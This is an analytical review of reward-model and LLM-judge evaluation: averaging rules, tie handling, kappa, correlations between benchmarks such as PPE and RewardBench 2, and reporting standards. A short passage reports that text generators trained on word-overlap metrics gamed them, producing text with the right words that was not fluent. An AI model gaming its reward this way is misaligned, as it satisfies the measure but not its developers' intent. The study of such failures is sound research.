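JudgeBench's official score is a micro average, in which every pair counts equally. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* points out that Liu and colleagues instead used a macro average, the mean of the four subject scores. Because JudgeBench has 154 knowledge pairs and 42 coding pairs, a coding pair counts almost four times as much as a knowledge pair in the macro average, which is enough to change which model ranks first.

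| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Macro | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 86.2% | 80.9% |
| Skywork's flagship | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% |

The flagship leads by three pairs (286 to 283) under the official rule but trails by almost three points under the macro average. Later papers also reuse such figures. The Skywork report gives 73.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is also a macro average; the micro average is about 71.7%. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists the same 73.4% in its 2026 comparison. Neither rule is better in general, and RewardBench 2 officially uses a macro average, the unweighted mean of its domain scores.

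Changing the judging prompt can also reverse the ranking of two judges. Frick and colleagues tested judges on PPE's human votes with prompts from two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. GPT-4o-mini beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 66.5% to 63.0% with the Arena-Hard prompt, but lost by 62.8% to 65.0% with the AlpacaEval prompt. So no single prompt is neutral. RewardBench 2 reports each judge's better result, which gives judges an option that scalar reward models don't have.

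When people can call two responses equal, a reward model's accuracy depends on how the evaluator handles those ties. Suppose people call the responses equal in 20 of 100 comparisons, and a reward model picks the preferred response in 68 of the other 80. Its accuracy is 85% if the evaluator leaves the ties out, and 68% if the evaluator includes them and the model matches none. A scalar reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so even a very good one will miss nearly all the ties.

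Norman and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They report plain agreement with the labels and also Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judge actually matches the labels and $p_e$ is how often it would match them by luck. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time and chance would give 50%, $\kappa$ is 0.70. On MT-Bench, an older set of chat comparisons with expert judgements, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its $\kappa$ was only 0.51.

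The paper attributes the gap between the agreement rate and $\kappa$ to chance agreement ($p_e$), which it puts at about one third. But with that value, 84.9% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of 0.77. Ties probably explain the rest of the gap, because the researchers excluded them from the agreement rate but apparently included them in $\kappa$.

Studies also use "consistency" to mean different things. In RMGAP, it means ranking four responses the same way after the prompt is reworded. Norman and colleagues measure whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical input and, separately, how often its verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench (0.992, where 1 is perfect), but swapping the responses changed 18.9% of its verdicts there and 36.7% on JudgeBench.

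### Candidates, labels and responses

Best-of-N scores are usually lower than pairwise scores, so a model's score on a benchmark with both parts depends on which parts are counted. The corrected version of Skywork's larger 2024 reward model scores 69.4% on RMB overall but 61.5% on the best-of-N lists alone.

Even within one benchmark, the source of the labels can change which of two reward models scores higher. InternLM2-7B-Reward scores 62.1% on PPE's human votes, above Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B's 59.2%, but it scores 60.0% on PPE's correctness pairs, below the other model's 64.1%.

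Results also depend on which models wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from closely related models, higher than other reward models did. This tendency remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark with responses from a single model family may therefore favour reward models from that family, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

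Even the same reward model can get different scores on the same test. Frick and colleagues give Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B an average of 56% on PPE's correctness pairs, while the Skywork report gives it 60.1%. Neither source explains the difference, but it probably comes from how one of the teams ran this model, because the two sources agree to within a point on five other reward models.

### Choices behind a policy result

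"Downstream performance" depends on even more choices. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the starting policy, the KL penalty and the checkpoint each changed how well the same reward model appeared to perform. The algorithm also matters. One reward model was the best of 17 at picking from 16 responses but added only 0.4 points when used in PPO. Results also depend on the benchmark. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the same training raised the ArenaHard score by 18.2 points and lowered the IFEval score by 20.8.

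How good a reward model looks also depends on the starting policy. Malik and colleagues started PPO from a model without any preference training, which scored 54.1. DPO on the preference data used for many of their reward models raises that score to 60.3, about the same as PPO with any of their nine good reward models of the same origin. The starting model therefore left room for an easy gain, which PPO achieved with all nine. Frick and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, and four of their nine policies ended slightly below the starting point. A mediocre reward model could look useful in the first experiment and harmful in the second.

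Studies with the same stated settings can still differ, because the effect of a given KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several training settings, which isn't comparable with the result of a single run.

### Do the benchmarks agree with each other?

Differences between benchmarks would matter less if they ranked reward models in a similar order, but studies disagree on whether they do. Liu and colleagues correlated reward models' scores on seven benchmarks. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* notes that the coefficient was only 0.03 between PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues report 0.89 for the same two tests.

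The difference comes from which reward models each team compared. The published scores allow the same calculation for several groups.

| Reward models | Number | Correlation between PPE votes and RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models from many developers, in the Skywork report | 24 | 0.04 |
| The same without QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 23 | 0.31 |
| Skywork V2 series | 8 | 0.93 |
| Models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment | 17 | 0.89 |
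| The same without the three trained on reversed preferences | 14 | 0.46 |

The eight Skywork V2 models share a recipe and differ mainly in size and base model, so the stronger ones tend to be better at everything. Similarly, a reward model with reversed preferences does badly on any test. Models from many developers have different strengths, so the choice of benchmark matters much more when comparing them.

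One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, has a large effect on the lowest figure. It ties for the highest RewardBench 2 score among the 24 models, at 76.7%, but gets only 52.3% on PPE's votes, where guessing would give 50%. This may be a real weakness, but a fault in running the model is also possible, because it has a modified architecture and the same base as the Skywork model whose PPE results differ between reports.

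The kind of label explains part of the disagreement. Across the same 24 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.47 with scores on PPE's correctness pairs and 0.04 with scores on its votes. Without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the correlations rise to 0.65 and 0.31. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a response is correct or follows instructions, so it should agree better with the correctness pairs.

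Norman and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked 21 judges by $\kappa$ on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and the original RewardBench. They write that 10 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, but their table of ranks shows 11. Llama 3.3 70B moved the furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Spearman's coefficient for these ranks is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of them. JudgeBench and much of RewardBench label responses by correctness, while MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred. JudgeBench and RewardBench therefore agree well, which the number of judges that changed rank doesn't show.

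Some of the movement in rank is also noise. On MT-Bench, the judges ranked 5th to 17th have a $\kappa$ between 0.430 and 0.465, and the 95% margin on each value is about 0.03, so a judge could move several places within this group by chance. JudgeBench has far fewer pairs, but its values range from 0.271 to 0.875, so large differences in rank there are more likely to be real.

All 21 judges were general-purpose language models, not trained reward models. The researchers used one prompt template, set the temperature to 0, and turned off or limited built-in reasoning in models that have it. Reasoning would probably help most on JudgeBench's hard problems, so allowing it could change the rankings there. The study is good evidence that one benchmark isn't enough for choosing a judge, but it can't show how much the rankings of scalar reward models would change between benchmarks.

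### Correlations from a handful of models

Researchers usually sum up how well a benchmark predicts policies in one correlation coefficient, and it is tempting to rank benchmarks by that number. PPE's accuracy on votes has 0.77, and RewardBench 2 has 0.87. But a coefficient from a few reward models is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a Pearson correlation $r$ from $n$ independent models is

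$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The inverse hyperbolic tangent stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the error is roughly normal, and the outer function converts the result back.

| Predictor and outcome | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE votes, policies after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
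| RewardBench 2, policies after PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| *R-Align*, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| *R-Align*, stricter score on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.99 |

The interval for PPE contains the interval for RewardBench 2, so these numbers are not evidence that either benchmark is the better predictor. Samples of these sizes would often produce a gap this large even if both benchmarks had the same true correlation.

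The formula also assumes that the reward models are independent, which makes some of the intervals too narrow. Malik and colleagues trained many of the 113 models themselves, often from the same base model and data with different settings. If the 113 models provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval is 0.74 to 0.94. The problem is worse for Wen and colleagues, whose 90 combinations come from ten reward models. Their Pearson correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N would have an interval of 0.64 to 0.83 with 90 independent results and 0.23 to 0.94 with ten. The appropriate interval is probably between these two.

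### Wide and narrow pools

A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. If a benchmark predicts policy quality along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation is high among reward models that range from terrible to excellent, because their differences are large compared with the scatter. The correlation is lower if all the models are excellent, because they differ less and the scatter is unchanged.

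If the spread of benchmark scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of its original standard deviation, the correlation becomes

$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With $r=0.87$ and $u=0.3$, the result is

$$\frac{0.261}{\sqrt{0.243+0.068}}\approx0.47.$$

The benchmark is as informative as before about any given difference in scores, but its correlation has almost halved.

Differences this large occur in practice. The Skywork report gives RewardBench scores for six of the nine reward models Frick and colleagues used, all between 87.6% and 93.8%. The scores of the 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment range from 21.9% to 89.3%. The standard deviation of the six scores is about a seventh that of the 17. A correlation of 0.87 in the wide pool would fall to about 0.23 in the narrow one, and with nine models chance could easily make it negative. So the negative correlation Frick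 and colleagues found for RewardBench is compatible with a strong positive correlation across all reward models.

This correction can't be applied automatically, because the relation may not be linear. In the PPO experiment, removing the three reward models with reversed preferences changed the correlation with RewardBench 2 from 0.72 to −0.72. The formula can't account for this change, because it can shrink a correlation but not reverse its sign. The worst reward models differ from the rest in a different way than the good ones differ from each other, so no single coefficient describes both groups.

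### Picking the best of many measures

Frick and colleagues tested seven measures on seven categories of prompts from the human votes, which gave 49 correlations with the policies' Arena scores. They did the same for five measures on five correctness benchmarks. They calculated these correlations from nine policies and used the same nine to identify the best predictors. The highest of many uncertain correlations tends to be an overestimate, as does the score of the best of many versions of a reward model.

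If all 49 measures were independent and had no real relation to the policies, the best measure would still typically reach a correlation of about 0.72 by chance with nine policies. The real measures overlap heavily because they use the same votes and reward models. If they amounted to only ten independent measures, the best would typically reach about 0.54 by chance.

The 0.77 for accuracy is more credible than a result from an unusual combination of measure and category would be, because most researchers would have chosen accuracy before seeing any results. The evidence is weaker for more detailed conclusions, such as the increase to 0.80 when the prediction uses each reward model's weaker categories. A fair test would fix the measure first and then apply it to policies trained with new reward models.

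The main RewardBench 2 result involves less such selection, because it relates one overall average to another. But Malik and colleagues chose the policy that wrote the 16 responses after finding that, with stronger policies, even the downstream benchmarks no longer correlated with each other. The 0.87 correlation was therefore measured under conditions that gave the benchmark a good chance to predict well.

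### What PPE and RewardBench 2 still disagree about

The 0.77 and the 0.87 do not conflict, given their intervals and the different pools and uses behind them. Malik and colleagues also ran PPE on their 17 reward models, which allows a better comparison. PPE's accuracy on votes, which predicted the DPO policies so well, can be compared with the PPO results.

That correlation is 0.89 across all 17 reward models, but −0.29 (interval −0.71 to 0.28) without the three trained on reversed preferences. Vote accuracy varies about half as much among the remaining 14 models as among those Frick and colleagues used, which explains some of the drop from 0.77. But this narrower range would only reduce the correlation to about 0.53, which is well outside the interval. The narrow range and small sample are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

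The remaining gap comes from the five reward models with a different base model or different training data from the rest. Among the other nine, the correlation is 0.12, but their policies' scores differ by only 1.2 points, which leaves little variation to predict. The studies' results therefore conflict on whether vote accuracy helps a developer choose among good reward models that don't share the policy's origin. It helped in the DPO experiment, where all nine of its reward models came from outside developers. In the PPO experiment, the three Llama-based reward models were among the most accurate on votes but produced the three weakest of the 14 policies.

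The two experiments use different algorithms, starting policies and measures of policy performance, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in their results. The effect of the measure would be the easiest to check. If the nine DPO policies still exist, someone could score them on the benchmarks that Malik and colleagues used, without training anything new.

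## Can the results be put into one scheme?

Researchers have proposed several ways to classify evaluations of reward models, but none has a clear place for every common measure. One reason is that many benchmarks and studies contain several measurements that belong in different classes.

### Three existing classifications

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates judging the policy from judging the reward model and describes four methods. The rollout method trains a policy on the learned reward and measures how much true reward the policy earns. Off-policy evaluation estimates the same thing from recorded data, which helps in medicine or driving, where trying out a policy could hurt someone. Distance functions such as EPIC compare the learned reward with the true one directly. In the fourth method, people inspect the reward function or watch the behaviour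 it produces.

Yu and colleagues divide evaluation methods into three classes: policy performance, distance metrics and interpretable representations. The last class covers methods that turn a reward model into an equivalent form people can read, such as a plot.

Malik and colleagues classify only benchmarks. They separate general benchmarks from those that test a single attribute, such as the ability to handle several languages, and from those for other kinds of input or reward model. The last group includes tests with images and tests of process reward models, which score each step of a solution.

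The table applies the three schemes to evaluations from earlier sections.

| Evaluation | Policy or reward model? | Class in Yu and colleagues' scheme | Class in Malik and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | reward model | none | general |
| PPE's best-of-K curves | partly both | policy performance, loosely | general |
| reWordBench | reward model | none | single attribute |
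| Gold reward during PPO | policy | policy performance | not a benchmark |
| EPIC distance in a maze | reward model | distance metrics | not a benchmark |

The scheme of Yu and colleagues has no class for preference accuracy, the most common measure for language models. Its classes also overlap. For example, it lists watching a trained policy's behaviour under interpretable representations, but this could equally count as policy performance. Best-of-K curves are hard to place because they measure the quality of the selected responses, as a policy evaluation does, but involve no training.

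Malik and colleagues put PPE in one class, but their comparison table has separate rows for its correctness and human-preference halves, and the rows differ in all five columns. For example, only the correctness half tests selection from more than two responses, and only the human-preference half has new prompts. The claim that "PPE predicts policy quality" is therefore incomplete unless the writer names the half and the measure. The same table lists reWordBench both as testing one attribute and as covering several skills.

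Two methods in the same class can also give different results. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that EPIC, when used to compare learned reward models, did not predict how well policies would do. EPIC compares rewards on transitions that could never happen, where a learned model's scores may be meaningless. The paper's own distance, DARD, compares rewards only on transitions that are roughly physically possible.

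*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) classifies reward models by what their output indicates, such as whether a robot has completed a task or how much progress it has made. A similar scheme would help with language models, where one number may show whether a reward model predicts votes, another whether it finds correct answers, and a third whether training on it improves a policy. Classifying each number by what it measures can put the two halves of PPE in different categories.

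### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Researchers who evaluate generated text have worked on a similar problem for longer. They develop evaluation metrics, which are programs or models that score a translation or summary so that developers can track a system's quality. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models do nearly the same job, but that researchers in the two fields rarely use each other's work.

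Researchers used metrics as rewards before RLHF became common. Early metrics counted the words a text shared with a reference, and systems trained on them learned to produce text that had the right words but wasn't fluent. Metrics that compared meaning reduced this problem. Metrics researchers had therefore already seen a form of over-optimisation, but the InstructGPT paper cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

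To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works those papers cited for keywords such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to another. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning. Keywords are a crude guide, since a paper can propose a metric without using the word, but the pattern was stable over the five years.

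Two small experiments test whether the separation matters. The first uses a multilingual version of RewardBench, in which a model picks the translation that people rated higher. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the difficult pairs and compared it with the two best models from the original test.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
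|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

The small metric has the best average for translations out of English but the worst of the three for translations into English. Over all four directions it averages 68%, while the other two each average about 72%. Its lead on Chinese may also be partly luck. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 pairs per direction, and a score of 80% would then have a margin of error of 8 points. The result still exposes a gap in the original study, which tested no translation metric before concluding that hard translations need more sophisticated methods.

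The second experiment uses SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries. Language models had to decide whether a source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. Their verdicts had Pearson correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human ones, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on SEAHORSE data. The metric had an advantage because it could learn the annotators' habits from that data. The best language model agreed with the human label 73.9% of the time, about as often as two annotators agree with each other (73%). Both experiments compare metrics with general-purpose language models used as judges, so they don't show how scalar reward models would do.

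Gehrmann suggests that reward model researchers could borrow established practice on ties, calibration and precise definitions of quality from metrics research, and that metrics researchers could learn to replace outdated models faster. Metrics research also distinguishes between segment-level tests, which check whether a metric ranks individual outputs correctly, and system-level tests, which check whether it ranks whole systems correctly. A metric can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

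The PPE results support distinguishing segment-level from system-level tests, because accuracy on individual votes predicted the quality of policies and accuracy at ranking language models did not. But the terms are hard to apply to reward model benchmarks. Gehrmann calls RewardBench 2 closer to a system-level test, although it measures whether a reward model can pick the best of four responses to one prompt, which fits Gehrmann's own definition of segment-level.

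### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Even an agreed set of classes would be little use if the benchmarks in a class measured different things. Social scientists check for this by testing convergent and discriminant validity. Suppose a school gives its pupils two reading tests and a maths test. If both reading tests measure reading, they should rank the pupils similarly (convergent validity) and agree with each other more than with the maths test (discriminant validity).

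In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and correlated the models' rankings. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, four because they barely separated the models and four because formatting problems distorted the scores.

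Scores on benchmarks of the same capability correlated strongly, but scores on reasoning benchmarks often correlated just as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks, so these results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some correlations were near zero or negative.

In a regression predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate, a shared scoring format mattered more (coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept (0.138). When format was reduced to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

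BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym, then has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

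A model that is better overall tends to do better on every capability test, so scores can correlate even when the tests measure different abilities. Weak correlation between safety tests may mean that "safety" covers several things rather than that the tests are bad.

A similar study of reward models would treat the models as the pupils and the benchmarks as the tests. It would need to measure each concept in more than one format to separate the concept's effect on scores from the format's.

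| | Pairs | Four or more responses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | PPE's votes | no major benchmark with human votes |
| Correctness | JudgeBench, PPE's correctness pairs | most of RewardBench 2, PPE's best-of-K |

The empty cell would hold a benchmark with human votes on groups of several responses. RMB has such groups, but its labels come from GPT-4. Without human votes on groups, a low correlation between PPE's votes and RewardBench 2 could come from the labels or from the format. Across reward models from many developers, RewardBench 2 agreed much better with PPE's correctness pairs than with its votes, which hints that the labels matter. Both PPE scores come from pairs, so the number of responses can't explain the difference, but the prompts and the models that wrote the responses also differ.

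The study would also need reward models from many developers. Desai and colleagues had 31 model families and treated each family as a unit when they estimated uncertainty, because related models tend to get similar results. They used about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 GPUs. Scalar reward models generate no text, so testing them should take less computing time.

Passing such a test would not show that a benchmark predicts training results. Several benchmarks all favoured the Llama-based reward models that did badly in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues.

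### A common protocol for computer-use agents

Researchers can avoid many differences between studies by testing every model in the same way. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) did this for judges of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop or mobile software. A judge reads a trajectory, the record of an agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning, and decides whether the agent completed its task.

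The benchmark has 1,019 trajectories, 43% of which are successes. Three people labelled each one independently, and all agreed on 75% of the original pool. Senior reviewers settled or discarded the other cases. The labelling took about 800 hours.

All 27 judges got the same prompt, the last five screenshots and the full text history, and none could use tools. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, and Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest, 69.4%. The choice of measure changed the winner even with everything else fixed, since Claude Opus 4.6 came first on balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures.

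On a harder subset of 284 trajectories, the best judge scored 69.7%, the same score a judge would get by always answering "fail". Testing them in a common setting also showed that every judge's most frequent error was accepting an unfinished task as complete.

Sun and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point but reversed 5% to 7% of the verdicts. Repeating the same input with random sampling reversed 6% to 9% of them. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Someone compiling a leaderboard can therefore ignore the choice of screenshots, but a developer who trains on individual verdicts can't.

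The protocol left out existing reward models built specifically for computer use, such as Web-Shepherd for websites and GUI-Shepherd for mobile apps. These models require their own input formats and cover only some platforms, so they couldn't run in the common setting. Sun and colleagues compared them only by their data and what their developers had released. A reader can learn which general model is the best judge under this protocol, but not whether a specialised one would beat it.

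The only specialised models in the results are OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, which the researchers trained for this protocol. The 9B model scored 86.1%, compared with 76.7% for its base model. Some of this gain could come from familiarity with the format. However, the two models were also the best open judges on two of three benchmarks from other teams, so they must have learned something more general.

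Researchers disagree about what a reward model test should measure. Sun and colleagues wanted to measure the model's own ability, separate from the software around it. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* argues that how a model is queried and what evidence it is shown are part of the evaluator, because they change the results. A shared prompt suits a test of the model alone. In a test of the whole evaluator, developers should be free to use the prompt and inputs that work best for their model, as long as they report them.

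### What studies would need to report

Pooling means combining results from several studies into one estimate. It doesn't require identical experiments, but readers need enough detail to tell which results answer the same question. The problems in earlier sections suggest that studies should report at least the following details.

| Part of the evaluation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Reward model | exact version, base model and training data; for a generative judge, also the prompt, sampling settings and order of responses |
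| Test | version, omitted items and the result for every item |
| Responses | the models that wrote them and the number per prompt |
| Labels | who or what made them, votes per comparison and treatment of ties |
| Score | pairs or groups, credit for ties and method of averaging |
| Policy | starting model and its results before training |
| Optimisation | algorithm, compute, KL penalty, scale of the reward scores, KL divergence reached, number of runs and rule for choosing a checkpoint |
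| Final measure | benchmark or judge, and margin of error |
| Correlation | every reward model included, the reason for including it and its scores on both measures |

Describing labels only as "human" is not specific enough, because agreement can depend on who the labelers are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early project that used four-way comparisons, where chance agreement would be 25%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of comparisons, but with their paid annotators on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task.

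*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that when a reward model is judged by optimising a policy against it, the algorithm, network architecture, compute and other settings could all affect the result, and that nobody knew which mattered most. Later experiments have shown that the starting policy, the KL penalty and the checkpoint have large effects, but no study has compared all of these choices together.

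The last row of the table matters most for pooling. Accuracy on PPE's votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the results of nine DPO policies and 0.89 with those of 17 PPO policies. A standard method averages the two on the scale used earlier for confidence intervals, weighting each by the number of models minus three:

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{6\,\operatorname{artanh}(0.77)+14\,\operatorname{artanh}(0.89)}{20}\right)\approx 0.86.$$

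The apparently strong evidence from 26 policies depends largely on three reward models trained on reversed preferences. Without them, the PPO correlation is −0.29 and the pooled figure falls to 0.17. A reader couldn't tell this from the two original coefficients alone.

### Should there be one standard test?

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) says that the lack of general, standardised benchmarks makes reward models hard to compare and improve. The problem remained in 2026, when papers still used different sets of benchmarks. In April, *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) used RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. In September, Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion reward models on five benchmarks, with RewardBench's successor in place of the original. In November, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) used RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, even though good reward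 models had long scored close to the maximum on the latter.

Even the same name can refer to different tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves the Ties domain out of RewardBench 2 and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other five domains to develop the judge's instructions. That leaves 1,263 of the 1,865 prompts, and only 60 for precise instruction following. The choice is reasonable for that study, but its averages can't be compared with those on the official leaderboard. Descriptions of benchmarks can also be wrong. The April and November papers both swap the sizes of RewardBench's safety and reasoning sections, so anyone who used those sizes to calculate an overall accuracy would get the wrong result.

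A standard would prevent much of this confusion, but it would have to favour some uses over others. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models, which score each step, often work better than outcome reward models, which score the whole answer, for choosing or searching among solutions. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards can work better because scores for individual steps are noisier and easier to exploit. A single ranking could therefore lead users to the wrong model for one of these two purposes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) had already recommended testing reward models in a way that resembles their use.

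How accurate a reward model needs to be also depends on its use. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* argues that a reward needs to be more faithful the harder a system optimises it. A model that is good enough to filter out failed attempts may be unsafe as a reward for a long training run, so a single accuracy threshold wouldn't suit both uses.

Some differences between reward models are also deliberate. A company's reward model may reflect the company's policy on which requests to refuse, and Gehrmann argues that such models are not really comparable. A public test with different rules would mark some of their intended behaviour as wrong. This objection is strong for safety and style but weak for arithmetic, where every developer wants the same answer.

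Developers can also tune their models to a fixed test, as may have happened with Skywork's flagship on JudgeBench. Gehrmann warns that if a few benchmarks guide the whole field, researchers will optimise for them and neglect what those benchmarks don't measure. If everyone relied on one test, there would be no independent results to reveal its mistakes.

Standard reporting avoids most of these objections because researchers can still choose a test that fits their purpose. But they can also try several tests and publish only the most flattering result. They could reduce that risk by naming the intended use and the test before seeing any results. If they also ran a small shared test, readers would have at least one result that they didn't select.
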